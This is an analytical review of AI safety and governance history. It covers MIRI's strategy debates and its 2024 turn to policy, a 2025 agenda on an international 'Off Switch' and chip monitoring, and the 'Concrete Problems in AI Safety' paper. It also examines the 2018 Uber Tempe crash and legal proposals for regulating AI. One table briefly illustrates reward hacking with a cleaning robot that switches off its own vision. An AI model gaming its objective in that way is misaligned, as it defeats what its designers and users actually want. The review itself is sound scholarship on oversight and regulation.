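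Muehlhauser replied that MIRI was doing more than Dai supposed. It had paid Shulman's salary for years, most of its publications were about strategy, and he had begun a series of posts on the subject. He repeated that technical work would produce strategic information, such as which problems might be too dangerous to discuss in public. When Dai asked what strategic information the work had produced so far, Muehlhauser answered that it had produced very little, since MIRI had only just started.

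They then discussed how much effort new strategic work would take. Muehlhauser thought that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few others had found most of the easy insights over the previous fifteen years but had written up only some of them. MIRI's strategy meetings quickly reached arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more and that nobody had published. Dai called this crazy and said that other people would have to work the arguments out again. Muehlhauser agreed that the situation was bad but said he had already tried to fix it. He said more money would not make Yudkowsky or Shulman write faster. Paying other people to interview them had mostly failed unless Muehlhauser took the notes himself, and he had little time for that while running MIRI.

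Dai's best point was that newcomers only had to catch up with what was public, not with the insiders' private knowledge, and that MIRI was discouraging them by suggesting otherwise. Another commenter agreed that rediscovering even a small part of the unpublished work could be worthwhile if more people then checked it. Muehlhauser did not want to discourage anyone, but he doubted that many people could reinvent what the insiders knew. He offered to post some unpolished thoughts on one strategic issue to see whether they would start a useful discussion, and later reported that the experiment seemed to have failed.

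One unsuccessful post is very weak evidence that an open discussion of strategy could not have worked. Muehlhauser also had no real answer to Dai's objection that mathematics being easier to promote does not make it more valuable. He attributed the objection to their underlying disagreement about whether Friendly AI research was helpful, which they planned to discuss in person with Yudkowsky.

The exchange explains why a published list of strategic questions might have mattered. Muehlhauser described an obstacle: outsiders couldn't tell what the insiders already knew. A list of open questions is an easy way to tell them. He had such a list, or at least enough of one for FLI to use, and MIRI could have published it alongside the mathematics.

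Dai also asked how MIRI would "get everyone to stop" if it came to believe that its work was speeding up dangerous AI. Muehlhauser left that question for the meeting too. About ten years later, how to get everyone to stop became MIRI's main concern.

### MIRI's reversal in 2024

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained in a strategy update why policy and communications would probably now come before research. MIRI (2024) aimed to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.

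Bourgon gave two main reasons. One was that technical research had gone badly. MIRI had begun a new, more engineering-heavy research programme in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". The other was that the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, which made them think there was even less time left to solve alignment.

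The other reason was that governments and the public were listening. A *TIME* article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs had been the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and the AI company Anthropic had signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon, who attended, wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of 2023. He still thought that policy was very unlikely to work, but every other plan seemed worse.

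Both changes came after 2013, so the reversal does not show that MIRI's earlier choice was unreasonable at the time. Nobody could have known then that the 2017 programme would fail or that senators would be asking about extinction ten years later. MIRI has also changed course often. It began in 2000, aiming to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to the alignment problem around 2003, when Yudkowsky stopped believing that more intelligent beings would also be more moral. From about 2006 to 2012, it mostly built communities of people who cared about the risks from AI.

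But Bourgon's account gives a reason that MIRI had not given in 2013 or 2014. The difficulties of reaching and enforcing an international agreement had seemed so obvious that, until recently, MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution. This judgement about politics goes back a long way. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that MIRI, then the Singularity Institute, had failed to recognise the importance of the political process. He quoted its prediction that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

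MIRI's published reasons for leaving strategy to others, which were about costs and comparative advantage, were probably incomplete. This matters for the claim that the technical agendas slowed governance research. Dividing up the work would imply nothing about the prospects of policy, but if MIRI's staff also thought policy was close to hopeless, people who looked to MIRI for guidance may well have picked up that view from conversations and blog posts, regardless of what was in the agenda.

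Not everyone at MIRI supported the new direction. In a footnote to Bourgon's post, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. She wanted MIRI to shift towards technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and the measurements behind them, and to address scientific advisers and decision-makers in AI companies more than the general public. MIRI's communications strategy that May partly reflected these requests, placing what it called technical governance research beside policy and communications, ahead of alignment research (MIRI, 2024).

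### The 2025 governance agenda

In May 2025 two members of MIRI's new Technical Governance Team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher 2025), an agenda of about 400 questions written for researchers and US national security officials. They present the agenda as their team's view, not that of MIRI as a whole, and sort the questions by four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI.

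Barnett and Scher prefer a scenario in which governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide, and later agree to use it. This would eventually lead to a halt on the most advanced AI development, perhaps for decades. In a second scenario, the US government runs a national project to build superintelligence before its rivals do. In a third, governments continue to leave companies mostly alone. In a fourth, countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Barnett and Scher rated the main risks in each scenario.

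| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian or otherwise harmful order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements and depend mostly on how they describe the scenarios. Their preferred scenario rates best partly because they assume countries have already managed to cooperate. They list the difficulty of reaching that point as a drawback but don't include it in the ratings. Someone who thought countries would cheat on a halt would rate its risk of war higher.

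Barnett and Scher apply much looser standards than Soares and Fallenstein did. They admit that many of their questions are still a step or two away from being well-defined research projects, and they mark some as not concrete at all. They mark others as better suited to governments or AI companies than to outside researchers. Most of their questions would fail the 2014 test of focus, because the answers would not help anyone design an aligned system.

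The question of who checks that a laboratory keeps a safety rule is now close to the centre of MIRI's work. One question that Barnett and Scher consider especially important is how governments can monitor the computing hardware they know about, so that nobody uses it to break a halt. This is more tractable than any question a researcher could have asked about inspection in 2014, because training the most advanced models now takes many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. Barnett and Scher warn that smaller projects could learn to build dangerous systems with far fewer chips, and inspectors would then again have trouble knowing where to look.

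## Why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out policy

Amodei and Steinhardt, who had questioned MIRI's strategy in October 2013, published their own list of technical problems with four co-authors in June 2016. Unlike MIRI's first agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expressed support for policy research before setting it aside.

### Accidents and everything else

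Amodei and colleagues begin with existing concerns about AI, including privacy, security, fairness, the economy, war and the long-term effects of very powerful systems. They "strongly support" work on several of these, and on policy, but their own subject is accidents, meaning unintended harm. They sort accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrate each kind with an office-cleaning robot.

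| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer writes down the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| The designer writes down the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, because it gets a reward for seeing no mess |
| The right objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone, because it can't ask about every object |
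| The system learns from too little data, or the wrong data | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| The system learns from too little data, or the wrong data | Distributional shift | Clean a factory as if it were an office |

The examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" include no employer for the designer and no regulator for the robot. Policy appears near the end of the paper, in a list of six related themes that get about a line each. The policy entry is a question about how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. It cites three works on automation and jobs and a 2011 law review article by Calo on open robotics. Calo had spoken at the Puerto Rico conference, as had Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and Michael Osborne, who wrote or co-wrote two of the works on jobs.

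Amodei and his co-authors call research on all six themes urgent and promising. But they give possible approaches and suggested experiments for each of the five accident problems, such as training a speech recogniser to detect when it is likely to make mistakes on a noisy recording or an unfamiliar accent, while policy gets a question and four references. They also cite the research-priorities document as covering "several other topics" besides accidents, but don't mention that these included law and economics.

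### The reasons they gave

Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems of the time. They also wanted to get away from superintelligence. Most public discussion of accidents had been about extreme scenarios, and they thought discussing them was unnecessary and likely to produce imprecise speculation. They cite Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, two critics of Bostrom's book who had made this complaint.

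The second reason explains why the paper discussed a cleaning robot, but it does little to explain the absence of policy. Many policy questions in 2016, such as those about driverless car crashes, concerned existing technology and didn't require any discussion of superintelligence. People who disliked speculation could also still care about policy. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity and assumed that a large gain in it would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Yet he ended by accepting that somebody might impose restrictions, in the spirit of the Asilomar guidelines, to halt AI research far short of human intelligence, and he thought it "certainly worth discussing" what to do in that direction.

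The demand for experiments excludes most policy questions. A machine learning researcher can train a speech recogniser and measure its mistakes within weeks, but cannot run an experiment on a country's liability rules.

The announcements gave the same reasons. In Google's, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Olah called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground concerns in real machine learning research. In OpenAI's, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. Neither announcement mentions policy, and both were addressed mainly to people who build AI systems.

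Amodei talked about his own reasons at more length that August on a Future of Life Institute podcast. According to Conn's *Transcript* (2016), he told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that his difference with people like Bostrom was tactical. He didn't rule out extreme scenarios, but he put great weight on being able to test an idea, see which part of the problem was real and try again. He was also interested in fairness and in the economic effects of machine learning.

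Baum, who worked on policy, brought up Google's photo software, which had labelled black people as gorillas, and asked whether the law should hold the company or its programmers liable for a harm that none of them had intended. He then asked Amodei about the paper. Amodei described how he had come to write it, and they didn't return to liability.

Baum later suggested that many engineers see social questions as somebody else's job. Amodei did not much mind if a large part of the field felt that way, as long as enough other people did the work, because "research is a process of specialization". He was talking about researchers who ignore safety, but the same argument would justify safety researchers in ignoring policy. Like MIRI's division of labour, it depends on other people doing the rest.

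### How people received it

The paper was well received. Amodei told Baum that journalists had presented it as the work of serious engineers, without mentioning killer robots. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, said these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought sceptics like Etzioni had mainly objected that the subject was vague, and could now see how to write a paper on it.

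People who worried about superintelligence also liked the paper. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called it a milestone. Her *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016) described its problems as comprehensive, "though likely non-exhaustive", and did not mention the missing policy questions, although the institute had attached questions about law and economics to its own open letter eighteen months earlier. Karnofsky, writing for Open Philanthropy, recommended the paper as a guide to the research on advanced AI that the funder would be most excited to support. Four of the paper's six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, so the endorsement was hardly independent, but applicants could learn from it what kind of proposal was likely to succeed.

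The narrow scope had a lot to do with this success. "Concrete Problems" served as the early outreach to builders that Steinhardt had raised with MIRI in 2013, and a section on regulation might have given sceptical engineers a reason to stop reading. That is a good tactical argument for leaving policy out, though none of the six authors made it publicly in 2016.

### The crash in Tempe

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, of the AI Now Institute at New York University, made the most direct criticism of the paper's scope. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2023), a short paper written for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, they looked for real cases that matched three of the original paper's five problems. For safe exploration, they chose two fatal car crashes. One involved an Uber test car, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates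 transport accidents, reconstructed it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself was travelling at about 44 miles an hour through Tempe, Arizona, with one Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

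The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "unknown object" and "vehicle" before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for people who cross in the middle of a block.

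With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted a collision. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, so that it could check that the hazard was real and the operator could take over. But it didn't alert her when the pause began. By the end of that second, the hardest braking that Uber permitted could not have prevented the crash. For such cases, Uber had programmed the car to sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

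The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

The failures in this account, and others that the NTSB found behind them, can be sorted by who could have prevented them.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Do the five problems cover it? |
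|---|---|---|
| The software lost track of the woman and did not expect her to cross there | Uber's engineers | Yes, roughly as distributional shift |
| The software suppressed braking for a second, because Uber feared false alarms | Uber's engineers and managers | Partly, as a badly chosen objective |
| Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests | Uber's engineers and managers | No |
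| Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one | Uber's managers | No |
| Supervisors rarely checked whether operators were watching the road | Uber's managers | No |
| Uber needed no safety review to test on public roads | Arizona and the federal government | No |

Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car only about five months earlier. It had installed a simpler tablet for recording unusual events, and using one person per car let it run more cars. A camera filmed every operator, but managers usually watched the video only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's videos. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan.

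Governments had asked for very little. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. The federal road safety agency invited them to submit a voluntary assessment of their own safety, which did not need its approval.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, so Raji and Dobbe overstate its finding when they write that it declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" to be the official cause. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, and traced those to the safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross. Raji and Dobbe's reading is still close to that of the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the failures of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" (IndustryWeek, *Uber Self-Driving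 Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB*, 2019).

The NTSB argued that a system under development is bound to fail in ways its engineers haven't foreseen, so the safety of a public test depends on what else is there to catch the failure. Better software could have prevented this particular crash. Uber later changed how the software tracked people and removed the one-second pause, and when it simulated the crash with the new version, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and never hit the woman. But Uber already knew which crash it had to prevent. An attentive operator would probably have been able to avoid this crash or make it less severe, and she would also have been useful in the next unexpected situation.

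The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars, with a plan for inattentive operators in each application, and that the state appoint experts to judge the applications. Deciding what such a plan should contain and working out how a state could judge its quality would have been concrete policy problems in 2016.

### The other cases

The other crash involved a Tesla in Florida in May 2016, a few weeks before "Concrete Problems" came out. Here, too, the safety mechanism depended on a person who didn't use it. The driver could have overridden the car's Autopilot at any time, but he relied on it too much and did not react.

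Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over subscribers' privacy. The example raises a more basic problem with the word "accident". A designer who knocks over a vase by mistake wants to know how to avoid it, but a company may be aware that its product harms somebody and continue because it profits. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise if US law had not protected video records so strictly.

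Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is weaker. A cancer hospital in Houston spent $62 million on an IBM system that recommended treatments. Privacy law kept patient records from its developers, who used guidelines and journal articles instead. Amodei and colleagues used "scalable oversight" to mean this kind of problem, where a system has to rely on a poor substitute for the real objective. Raji and Dobbe also link the project's closure to its failure to adapt to a 2018 drug discovery, but their source for the closure is from 2017.

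### Whether the scope was fair

The obvious reply to Raji and Dobbe is that researchers may choose their subject. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers only errors in machine learning, and a manager's decision to remove the second operator from a test car is not such an error. The paper also names the subjects it leaves to others. This is a convincing defence of Amodei and colleagues.

The justification for leaving out policy works less well for the term "AI safety". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave this broad name to a narrow subject, both in its title and in its text, which notes that public discussions often use the term to mean accident risk. A student who learned the term from the paper could easily conclude that policy was a neighbouring topic and not part of safety.

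*Concrete AI Safety Problems*, a set of course notes from Simon Fraser University, presents "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as the realistic alternative to stories about superintelligence. The lecture *Safety*, from the course Machine Learning in Production, cites the paper on its "AI Safety" slide, but it also teaches hazard analysis, an older method that engineers use on whole systems. Researchers kept to technical categories when they revised the paper's list of problems. The organisers of ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) has a fourth heading, systemic safety, for hazards that arise when people put AI to use, but the problems it lists are still technical.

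Other writers used the term more broadly. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) counts research on AI arms races and how to avert them as part of AI safety, and describes lively policy discussions growing out of the field. A few courses and papers can't show how most people used the term. The narrow usage already existed when Amodei and colleagues reported it, so they probably did more to strengthen it than to create it.

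The argument about the name has continued. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the view of the field as a branch of safety engineering the Engineering Conception, and objects that it leaves out work a broader definition would include. But safety engineers often study organisations as well as machines. Dobbe relied on that tradition when he returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), arguing that people can design safety only into whole systems, never into a model alone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues that individuals make bad decisions all the time, but these lead to accidents only when the structure around them allows it. In Tempe, the operator looked away from the road, and Uber had already removed the colleague and switched off the automatic braking that might have made up for it.

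## Legal scholarship on regulating AI, 2014 to 2017

In September 2014, more than three years before the crash in Tempe, Calo proposed a federal body with the expertise to judge machines like Uber's self-driving car. By 2017 two other American lawyers had published more detailed proposals. All three drew on older legal work about the internet, defective products and the regulation of medicines, and began without relying on a list of open problems.

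### Robots and internet law

Calo came to robots from cyberlaw, the legal scholarship on the internet that began in the mid-1990s. People in every state could buy from a website based in one, so judges had to decide, for example, whether Pennsylvania's courts could hear a case against a California company because people in Pennsylvania could use its site. In April 2014 Calo took a paper on robots to We Robot, a yearly conference on robotics, law and policy that began in Miami in 2012, and he was also on its organising committee. Robohub's *WeRobot2014 conference and the diffusion of robots into society* (2014) included a commentator's opinion that Calo's paper explained better than any other what makes robots distinctive for the law.

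Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) names embodiment, emergence and social valence as three qualities that set robots apart from the internet.

Embodiment means that software can now hurt people physically. In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), written for the Brookings Institution, Calo explained why this matters in court. If Word crashes and destroys an important document, the document's owner cannot sue Microsoft, because American tort law (the law of compensation for harm) mostly excludes purely financial losses. That exclusion doesn't apply to physical injuries, such as a leg broken by faulty software.

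Emergence means useful behaviour that the operator could not have predicted. An artist had written a program that bought random things on Amazon. Calo thought that if it bought something illegal, many criminal statutes would not apply to the artist, because they require intent. Tort law has a similar difficulty, since liability usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Calo worried about victims without perpetrators, where a robot had hurt someone and nobody had to compensate them.

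Social valence is the tendency to treat robots as if they were alive. For example, soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to rescue military robots. The law divides the world into persons and things, and has no category for robots that people treat this way.

Calo expected progress in robotics to come mainly from solving known problems and lowering costs, and he told readers they would find no references to HAL or C-3PO.

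Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, admired the article but rejected its method. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), he objected that a technology has no essential qualities apart from how people use it. Thirty years earlier, he noted, people might have said that the essential quality of a cell phone was making calls away from home. He argued that physical injury stands out to lawyers only because judges and Congress had already limited liability for the other harms that computers cause. Without those limits, a program that crashed the stock market would look as troublesome as a robot that broke a leg.

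Balkin did not separate robots sharply from AI programs without bodies. He thought the main question was how to divide rights and duties among the people involved, such as owners, programmers and retailers, when a machine causes harm or creates something valuable. He also described a "substitution effect", in which people put machines in the place of humans or animals for some purposes and not others, often opportunistically.

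Balkin's broader subject better matches the AI laws that governments have passed since then, many of which cover software without a body, including hiring tools and language models. Calo's other two qualities fit such software well, since it behaves unpredictably and people talk to it as if to a person. Cofone (2018) used versions of all three qualities to work out which legal analogies suit AI agents.

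### Calo's advisory commission

The Brookings paper opens with a case in which a regulator lacked expertise. When Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves, Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for electronic causes. The department's road safety agency could not analyse the software, so it asked NASA, which cleared Toyota in February 2011. Calo did not think the government could rely on NASA every time.

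He gave other examples of officials getting robots wrong. In 2011 Nevada became the first state to pass a law on driverless cars, and it defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which AI replaced a human operator in any respect. Cars already on sale met this definition because of their crash-avoidance systems, so the state had to replace it. The Federal Aviation Administration at first avoided the subject of privacy when planning for drones, because its expertise was in safety.

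Calo proposed a small commission of engineers and lawyers that would fund basic research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, bring together companies and academics, and submit briefs to courts in cases involving complicated software. It would not issue rules, at least at first. He hoped a decent salary and the appeal of the subject would attract people who would otherwise stay in industry.

Calo conceded that existing bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could do some of this. But if robotics became as important as cars or broadcasting, he wanted the core of an agency to be in place already, so that it could later regulate robotics "in earnest". That remark gave his critics some support. The libertarian magazine *Reason* replied in *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* that, despite his good intentions, bureaucratic precedent was against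 him.

### Scherer on regulating AI in advance

Matthew Scherer, an attorney in private practice, thought legal scholars had met the prospect of AI regulation with "radio silence". In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) explained why regulators would struggle to control AI before it caused harm.

Scherer compared AI with the dangerous technologies of the twentieth century. A nuclear plant is expensive and easy to see, and its workers have to be on site, so inspectors know whom to visit and where. But a person can contribute to an AI project from the lobby of a train station, and the contributors may live in different countries. Scherer found that nine people had made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine learning code, on one day in April 2015. They worked in at least four countries, and two gave no location. A company may also assemble its system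 from parts whose makers never imagined that use, and the code may be secret. A flaw in an AI system may be invisible even to the firm that sells it, whereas mechanics understand how a car's 30,000 or so parts work together.

Suing after a system causes harm is also difficult, because developers want AI to find things they did not expect, which makes it awkward to ask what they should have foreseen. Scherer's example was C-Path, a program for predicting how breast cancer would progress. It found that the tissue around a tumour was a better guide than the cancer cells themselves, which contradicted prevailing medical opinion. A court might also decide that whatever a system learned after its sale was a superseding cause, an intervening event that releases the original maker from liability, and this could leave the victim with nobody to sue.

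Scherer still thought regulation could work, because large companies were taking over the field. Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind, and governments and big institutions ran most of the fastest computers. He was largely right about this concentration, given the number of chips the most advanced models now need. But his worry about scattered developers still applies whenever a company releases a model that anyone can download and modify.

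Scherer then asked which institution should do what. Legislators are elected, so they should decide how much risk the public ought to accept, or whether people must keep control of some military and police decisions. But they rarely have technical knowledge or the time to acquire it. An agency can hire specialists and act before anyone gets hurt, though he doubted that this advantage would be as large for AI as for older industries. An expert in current methods may be a poor judge of later ones, and the few people who understand a new technology can earn more in companies. Agencies still have this hiring problem.

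Courts are good at establishing what happened in one case and dividing the blame, but bad at judging a whole technology, because they see it only when it has hurt somebody. An investment program that makes its users richer overall comes to court only over its one disastrous trade. Each side also hires its own experts, and a jury may not be able to tell whose testimony is unsound.

### One injury under Scherer's scheme

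Scherer proposed giving each institution the job that suited it. A legislature would pass an Artificial Intelligence Development Act stating the goals, and an independent agency would test and certify AI systems. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, and certification would change only what an injured person had to prove in court.

Suppose a grocery chain's delivery robot knocks a woman down, costing her $1 million in lost earnings and medical bills. One company designed the software, another built the robot, a distributor sold it, and the grocery chain runs it.

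| The robot | What she must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, and the designer carelessly skipped an obvious test | That the designer was negligent | The designer |
| Certified, and nobody was careless | Negligence, which she can't | Nobody, so she bears the $1 million |
| Not certified | That the robot caused her injuries | Any of the four companies, for the full amount |
| Certified, but the distributor then altered it to go faster | Negligence if she sues the designer or builder, only causation if she sues the distributor or grocery chain | The distributor or grocery chain, for the full amount |

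In the uncertified case, liability is strict and joint and several, so she can collect everything from the grocery chain, which must then try to recover a share from the others. If the designer has gone bankrupt, the chain may bear the loss, which gives it a reason to look closely at an uncertified robot before buying one. In the altered case, a judge would first hold a hearing to decide at what point the robot stopped matching the certified version, and companies further up the supply chain would keep their protection.

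Scherer's proposal includes a public fund for people who win a negligence case over a certified system but can't collect. As he describes it, the fund pays only if all the companies involved are insolvent. If the careless designer is bankrupt but another company, which was not at fault, is solvent, the person who won the case seems to get nothing.

The scheme is fair to victims only if the agency refuses to certify dangerous systems or makes them much safer. Suppose a type of robot causes 100 such injuries a year, with damages of $1 million each, and victims can prove negligence in 20 of them. The companies would pay $100 million a year without a certificate and $20 million with one. They would apply if the review cost them less than $80 million, but the other 80 victims would get no compensation. The companies' saving grows as negligence gets harder to prove, and Scherer had just explained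 that it would be hardest to prove for systems that learn.

The agency would also write the rules for testing before certification. Scherer suggested barring tests on networked computers, on machines that can handle physical objects, and on systems above a certain level of computing power. Companies that followed these rules would not face strict liability for their tests. His scheme works poorly for a disaster larger than any company could pay for, because the threat of a lawsuit then loses its deterrent effect. Scherer accepted that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, rigorous approval before sale might be necessary.

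### Tutt's approval agency

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt 2017) argued that the most dangerous systems should need approval before sale, as medicines do from the Food and Drug Administration. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, acknowledged a debt to Calo's Brookings paper but proposed regulating a wider category than robots. He thought the new development was that programmers had begun to train software instead of writing out its steps, and this was as true of a program that screened job applicants as of a robot.

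His agency would sort algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain. The scale runs from programs whose steps are fixed in advance, through "black boxes" that nobody can fully explain, to systems as intelligent as a person and systems that improve themselves. Most software would not be scrutinized. For the rest, the agency could set standards, require disclosure to the public or to a few outside experts, or require approval, which it could limit to certain uses, such as motorway driving.

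Under one of Tutt's sample standards, a company would have to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving car was involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012. Under another, a program that screened job applicants could not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20% among the people it favoured.

It would be hard to show that a car meets the driving standard. If its true rate were 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the chance of its driving *m* hundred million miles without one would be about e^(−1.13*m*). That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 2.65, so a car with no fatal accidents would have to drive about 265 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it met the standard. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve years, and a major software update might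 restart the count. If the same fleet injured nobody, it could meet Tutt's limit of 80 injuries per 100 million miles in about two months. An agency would therefore have to approve cars on injuries, simulations and near misses, or let them drive in public to collect the evidence for approval. Under Scherer's rules, the company could start selling the cars and pay damages for every death they caused.

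Tutt's main evidence was the FDA's history. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a sweet-tasting liquid used as antifreeze and sold it without testing for toxicity. The liquid was poisonous, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The following year Congress let the FDA review new drugs before sale. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects around the world, Congress required properly controlled trials. Tutt wanted the government to act on algorithms before they caused a comparable disaster. The same history can also be discouraging, since Congress gave the FDA these powers only after the disasters.

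W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at Michigan, proposed a less drastic measure in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017). He argued that the existing FDA should make developers of medical algorithms disclose how the algorithms work, so that hospitals and insurers could help evaluate them. Tutt's idea became popular again after ChatGPT's release, but also drew criticism. R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* opposed requiring approval as part of an "onslaught" of regulation. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, which discusses Tutt's article, warned of box-ticking and of companies capturing the regulator.

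### Electronic persons

European lawyers were also debating who should pay for harm that nobody had foreseen. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for civil law rules on robotics. Parliament suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, a register of robots and an EU agency to provide expertise. It also asked the Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

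Legal personality lets companies own property and be sued, and having it doesn't imply consciousness. Scherer had mentioned a similar arrangement for AI systems as one alternative to his own scheme. An AI system would own assets, and its owners would be protected from most lawsuits unless the system had too little money or a court found some other reason to hold them responsible.

The fund may be too small. If a robot with $100,000 causes $1 million of damage, the victim is $900,000 short, and an owner who chose to put in only $100,000 has saved money. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this kind of abuse central to their reply later in 2017, *Of, for, and by the people*. They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, but argued that a robot can't be meaningfully punished and that the people behind it could use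 it to shield themselves from liability. They thought legal personhood for robots was morally unnecessary and would make it harder for others to enforce their rights.

Their argument does not rule out a narrow version in which the owner remains liable for whatever the robot's fund can't cover. But this would add little to ordinary insurance, so it is hard to see why anyone would want it.

### The right to explanation

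The other dispute concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law adopted in 2016 and applied from 2018. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, both at Oxford, wrote in 2016 that it would effectively give people a "right to explanation" of decisions an algorithm had made about them. They pointed out that this would be a serious problem for companies whose models nobody could explain.

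Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied that no such right existed. The words about obtaining an explanation are in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but isn't binding. The binding article on automated decisions gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their opinion and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and her colleagues read as a description of how the system works in general.

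On their reading, a bank that refused a woman a loan would have to tell her that its software considers income, missed payments and length of employment, but not that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely settled the dispute in favour of a right to an explanation. An Austrian customer had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. Wachter and Mittelstadt had lost the argument about what the GDPR required, but in 2017 they and Chris Russell had recommended this second kind of explanation, which was a good idea for how to comply with it.

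### What became law by 2026

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) found that lawmakers in the United States and the EU were turning to risk regulation because the harms of AI strain ordinary liability law. The EU went furthest. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, requires companies to check high-risk systems against legal requirements before selling them. This is the nearest equivalent to the approval Tutt proposed, though the differences are large. The high-risk list depends mainly on what a system is for, such as hiring or credit scoring, rather than on how hard it is to explain. Companies also do the checking themselves for most high-risk systems.

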